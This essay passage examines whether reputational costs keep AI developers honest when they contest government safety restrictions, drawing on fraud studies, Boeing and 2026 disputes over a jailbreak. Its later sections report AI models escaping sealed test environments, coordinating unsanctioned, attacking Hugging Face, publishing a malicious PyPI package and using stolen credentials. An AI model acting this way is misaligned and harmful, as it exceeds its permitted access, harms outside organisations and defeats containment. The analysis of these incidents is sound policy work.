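A company that contests one restriction will often face the same officials over the next. If outsiders find out that its objection was wrong, those officials will discount what it tells them next time. Customers may also buy elsewhere, staff may leave for a company they trust more, and investors may pay less for its shares. A company that expects these consequences has a reason to object only when it is right.

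### How reputation could keep objections honest

Reputation works like the stake in the earlier example, except that nobody has to collect it in advance. In that example, lifting a restriction was worth 100 units to the company, and the risk of losing a stake above 25 units deterred companies that were wrong. A reputation worth more than 25 units would deter them too, provided that every company that lost its case also lost its reputation.

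Often it would not, because reputation disciplines a company only under certain conditions:

- **The truth has to come out.** If outsiders learn of only half the adverse findings, the company's good name has to be worth more than 50 units to deter it. If they learn of one in ten, it has to be worth more than 250.
- **The audience has to remember.** Officials change jobs, and their successors may not know who was right last time. CAISI lost two directors in the first seven months of 2026.
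- **The company has to expect more disputes.** A firm that is about to run out of money, or that sells one product and plans no others, loses little if nobody believes it next year.

Frontier developers meet the last condition, since they release new models every few months. The June dispute did not meet the first condition, because it ended without a public verdict on the jailbreak. Anthropic has therefore neither gained nor lost much credit for the accuracy of its objection. Settlements often have this effect, and neither side bears the loss when it agrees to one.

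### What investors have punished

Economists estimate the value of a reputation from share prices. When news of misconduct breaks, they measure how far the company's shares fall relative to the market, subtract the fines and other legal costs, and count the rest as lost reputation.

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, estimated the reputational losses of all 585 American companies that federal authorities pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. On average, the companies lost 38% of their market value. About a quarter of that loss corrected a price that the false accounts had inflated, and about 9% reflected expected legal penalties. The remaining two-thirds was lost reputation, more than 7.5 times the legal penalties.

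The study covers only companies that got caught. Karpoff and colleagues very roughly estimate what share of fraudulent companies that was by dividing the number of enforcement actions by the number of companies that restated their accounts. The result is 40%, or 80% if half of the restatements were innocent. The true share is probably lower, because a company that hid its fraud well would never have restated its accounts.

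Polluters seem to pay only the legal penalties. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as the penalties cost them, leaving almost no loss to attribute to reputation. According to a summary of the same title by the investment firm Mirova, the study covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, with documented fines for 148. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed the result and found no significant reputational loss, on average, in more recent cases.

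The likely explanation is that investors and customers punish a company for cheating them, and care much less when it harms somebody else. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) tested this on British cases. At the time, British regulators normally announced a case only when it was over, along with the size of the fine, so investors learned everything at once. News of an American case can come out over years. From 341 cases between 2001 and 2011, the researchers kept the 40 that involved listed companies and had no earlier leak or other news to confuse the result.

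In 26 of those cases the company had harmed its own customers or investors, for instance by selling them unsuitable products, and its shares fell by an average of 2.62% over three days. In the other 14 it had harmed third parties, for instance by neglecting checks against money laundering, and its shares rose by an average of 0.24%, which is not statistically different from zero. Fourteen cases are too few to rule out a fall of about 2%, but the difference between the groups was statistically significant. Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fines.

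None of these studies measured what happens to a company that contests a safety decision and turns out to be wrong. Being wrong is usually less disgraceful than fraud, so the penalty is probably smaller.

### Why the usual penalty may miss AI developers

The people whom a jailbroken model would hurt are mostly not the developer's customers. If someone used Fable 5 to break into a hospital, the hospital might never have bought anything from Anthropic, while the attacker might well be a paying subscriber. The British evidence suggests that the developer's share price would fall after such an attack mainly because investors expected fines, lawsuits and new restrictions.

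Customers may even reward a mistaken objection, because they want the product back. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that executives from Adobe, Zoom and Google signed the open letter that opposed the June order and said there was no "real risk to justify it". Most of the signers had not seen Amazon's report. Whether the jailbreak was trivial or serious, Anthropic could expect their thanks for objecting.

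Some of these customers, such as banks and software companies, run systems that attackers would target, so they would care a great deal if Anthropic had misled them about Fable. A small business or a town hall with old software could also be attacked, but it lacks their influence over the company.

In a column for VoxEU, Armour, Mayer and Polo conclude that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties, because the market penalizes such harm so little. California's limit of $1 million per violation for false statements by AI developers is tiny by that standard. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its latest funding round, and a 2.62% fall in that valuation would have cost them about $25 billion.

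### Boeing after the 737 MAX

Boeing's customers reacted after its confidence in the 737 MAX proved misplaced, because the grounding left airlines unable to fly jets they had paid for. In 2019, cancellations exceeded new orders by 87 aircraft. By January 2020, Boeing had reported its first annual loss since 1997 and put the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion, much of it compensation to airlines. Boeing settled a federal criminal charge in January 2021 for $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the families of the 346 people who died in the crashes.

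Very little of this was a penalty for what Boeing told the public in March 2019. The 20-month grounding would have cost about as much if the company had asked for it on the first day. Not every airline lost faith in Boeing. In June 2019, with the jets still grounded, British Airways' parent company signed a letter of intent to buy 200 of them. Its chief executive, Willie Walsh, had boarded the ash test flight nine years earlier. Airlines that want a large jet have one other main supplier, which has a long waiting list. AI customers can switch to a rival much faster, so a developer that lost their trust might lose their business sooner.

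The regulator's behaviour is closer to what the theory predicts. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded 171 jets the next day, whereas in 2019 it had waited three days after the second crash, and it later barred Boeing from raising production. Boeing said it agreed with the grounding. The evidence was also clearer in 2024, because the hole in the aircraft was visible, so Boeing's damaged reputation explains only part of the difference.

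### Anthropic's standing with officials

Officials had lost trust in Anthropic before the June order, though nobody has pointed to an earlier safety objection by the company that proved false. Axios reports that the administration first threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the order, over the telecoms firm that had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic's additions to the approved list of Mythos users also damaged trust among national security officials. This is a fair reason to doubt a company, since it concerns whether officials can rely on what it tells them.

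Other complaints were about Anthropic's manner. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's first response to the jailbreak was "this is not a real issue", while a source close to the company said Anthropic had not refused to resolve the problem. The first source suggested that the solution might be a change of attitude, so that nobody felt dismissed. Fortune (2026) reported that when the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

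A reputation for rudeness does not keep objections honest, because a company's manners don't determine whether it is right. If officials reward charm, companies will invest in charm. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group that favours innovation, similarly predicted to Bloomberg Government that companies would compete for political favours instead of building better products.

#### Warnings that came back

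Anthropic's own warnings also counted against it. It had repeatedly described its Mythos-class models as too dangerous for the general public, and the digital rights group EFF, which opposed the June order, says these statements fed public anxiety. David Sacks had accused the company of "fear-mongering" the previous October. By June, anyone who wanted to show that a bypass of Fable's safeguards mattered could quote Anthropic's warnings about the capabilities those safeguards restricted.

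The warnings do not contradict the objection, because they concerned the model without safeguards. They were also better evidence than most company statements, since Anthropic gave up sales by keeping Mythos from the public. Critics who see the warnings as advertising have a point, because calling a product frighteningly capable also praises it. But if a warning makes a later restriction more likely, a developer has a reason to keep quiet about the next dangerous ability it finds. Outsiders would then lose useful evidence, and the developer's more consistent statements would not be evidence about the jailbreak.

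#### The share listing

By the time of the order, Anthropic had filed paperwork to list its shares, and Herrera and Nolan call the controls an existential threat to the company. The prospect of a listing made the return of Fable 5 more valuable, which gave Anthropic a stronger motive to object even if it was wrong. But a listing also makes deception riskier. Securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about anything important, and the accounting study shows what happens to those that do. A listed developer that called a jailbreak harmless while its own tests showed otherwise would risk shareholder lawsuits as well as embarrassment, so its specific factual claims should carry somewhat more weight.

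### What the public thought

Polling suggests the June objection persuaded few people. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 American adults conducted between 18 and 29 June, during the dispute. Thirty percent of respondents trusted the government more to judge the safety of AI models, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and more than half chose neither. Republicans preferred the government by 38% to 9%. Only 9% of all respondents thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public, and 89% wanted independent reviews of the most powerful models.

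The survey measured trust, not whether respondents thought the order was right. Someone might trust the government more in general and still think it made a serious mistake over Fable 5.

Anthropic had done better with the public in February, during its dispute with the Pentagon. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll of 1,976 adults in which 47% called penalising the company government overreach and 29% called it necessary for national security. The polls asked different questions, so the comparison is loose. But the theory of costly signals would predict the contrast, because the company was turning down a customer's terms at some cost to itself in February, whereas in June it wanted to keep selling.

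### Whether developers will share less

A developer that gives its model to government testers also gives them the means to shut it down. A cyber law expert who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government asked why any developer would collaborate if it believed the government's tests were inaccurate and led to such drastic action. Private partners pose a similar risk. Amazon found the bypass, and one of its engineers told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched".

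So far developers have promised officials more access. Anthropic agreed to give government partners early versions of its models and safeguards, and OpenAI let officials approve GPT-5.6's first customers. But a developer that hands over a model can still withhold its own worrying test results. Testers would have trouble detecting this because they would not know what results existed.

### What an incident record changes

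OpenAI's record will now affect how outsiders read its objections to safety restrictions. On 21 July 2026 it disclosed that several of its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

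Suppose officials now ordered OpenAI to stop testing hacking agents without safeguards, and the company replied that its test environments were secure. An outsider who would once have put the chance that the order was mistaken at 30% might now start at 10%. In the earlier table, a neutral test that supports the company raises a 30% chance to 70%, but a 10% chance only to 37%. OpenAI would need much better evidence than in June.

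The record should count for less in a dispute over a different issue. The break-in shows that OpenAI failed to contain its agents, but it is weak evidence about whether a particular jailbreak of a released model gives attackers anything new. The lawsuit's claims are only allegations for now, but the case may eventually add to the record, because a court can make a company produce documents it would never have published.

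### Anthropic's report on itself

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. In each case, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

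In the strangest incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. The package ran on 15 real computers, including one that belonged to a security company. The model then stole and used the company's credentials. Willison (2026) wrote that, after OpenAI's break-in, the incidents were becoming "something of a pattern".

There is a good case for giving Anthropic credit for disclosing the intrusions, since the two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed them and it might have been able to keep them secret. It began the search on 23 July, found the incidents the next day and published within a week. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks in a headline whether the report was marketing. That seems unlikely to be the main motive, because the report describes break-ins through weak passwords and exposed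 pages and says the models used no complex techniques.

Other facts reduce the credit Anthropic deserves for disclosing. Once OpenAI had confessed, people would have asked other developers whether they had checked, and silence would have looked bad. Anthropic also had to tell the victims, any of whom could have gone public.

Anthropic's initial interpretation was more favourable to itself than the evidence supported. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the models to behave as their makers intend. It also noted that its newest model had stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic withdrew much of this in a later assessment. It now thinks the models' reasoning leaned towards treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real, and it regrets relying so heavily on what Claude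 said it believed. When researchers reran the newest model from points in the same incident, it usually kept attacking, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

Anthropic had also missed an incident, its fourth, which dated from January 2026. It found the incident in August while assembling transcripts for METR to review. Its first search had overlooked a whole set of test runs with internet access, and preparing for outside review led the company to find them before METR had examined anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

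METR's agreement for that review has much better terms than companies usually give. Its investigators can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may tell them confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. A separate METR review, of part of Anthropic's August risk report, had weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal report and that Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, but because it could have suppressed the review, readers have to wonder whether it suppressed others. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

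#### Does self-reporting earn belief?

Anthropic's disclosures should earn it some trust, mostly on facts. It volunteered numbers that embarrassed it and corrected its account when it learned more, which is a reason to trust the next numbers it reports. But its first interpretation of those numbers was too favourable, so words such as "narrow" and "minor" in its objection of 12 June deserve less weight.

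A reputation for candour can make a company's objections much more persuasive. In the earlier example, companies under justified restrictions objected 80% of the time, and an objection raised the chance that the restriction was mistaken from 30% to 34%. If an outsider thinks a candid company would object to a justified restriction only 50% of the time, its objection raises the chance to 45%. One honest report about a test environment does not establish that a company would be this restrained about objecting when its revenue is at stake, so the right figure for Anthropic is probably between 34% and 45%.

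Incident counts can also mislead. A developer that searches 481 million transcripts will find more incidents than one that searches none, so an outsider who compares only the totals may trust the wrong company. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* notes that the incidents have raised questions about disclosure standards. If a rule required every developer to search its records the same way, their totals would be comparable, and developers that search thoroughly would not look worse than those that don't.

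### Silence and retaliation

A company that stays quiet about a mistaken restriction protects its relations with officials but harms other people. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that companies had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own software, and that the order shortened the time they had to prepare before attackers caught up. She added that broad limits on foreign staff could slow repairs and push people towards less transparent workarounds. Silence also leaves officials without evidence that they made a mistake, so they are more likely to repeat it.

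Fear of retaliation is the main reason for a developer to stay silent. EFF argues that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for publicly refusing its terms, and that the sanctions would have cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars had a court not intervened. EFF filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but a federal judge had also found retaliation likely. The June order is harder to classify. Transformer wrote that the government's bad relations with Anthropic made it difficult to tell whether the motive was safety or a wish to crush a company the government disliked. Such relations also hurt officials who act on a sound safety concern, because they give outsiders a reason to doubt those officials that is unrelated to the model.

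The risk of retaliation can make a company's objection more believable, but only if someone checks whether the objection is right. Retaliation resembles the nonrefundable payment in the earlier example because a company bears the loss whether or not it is right. In that example, reviewers lifted 80% of mistaken restrictions and 20% of justified ones, so a payment between 20 and 80 units deterred only companies that were wrong. Without reviewers, both kinds of company have about the same chance of getting a restriction lifted, so a threat that silences one will silence the other. Even with good reviewers, a threatened loss of more than 80 units silences companies that are right.

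Others can sometimes object on behalf of a company that is afraid to. Officials would find it harder to punish over a hundred signers from many companies than a single developer, and Legion LegalTech sued over the June order when Anthropic did not. But customers and colleagues rarely have the evidence, and the only company that could have published its tests on the first day also had the most to fear from officials.
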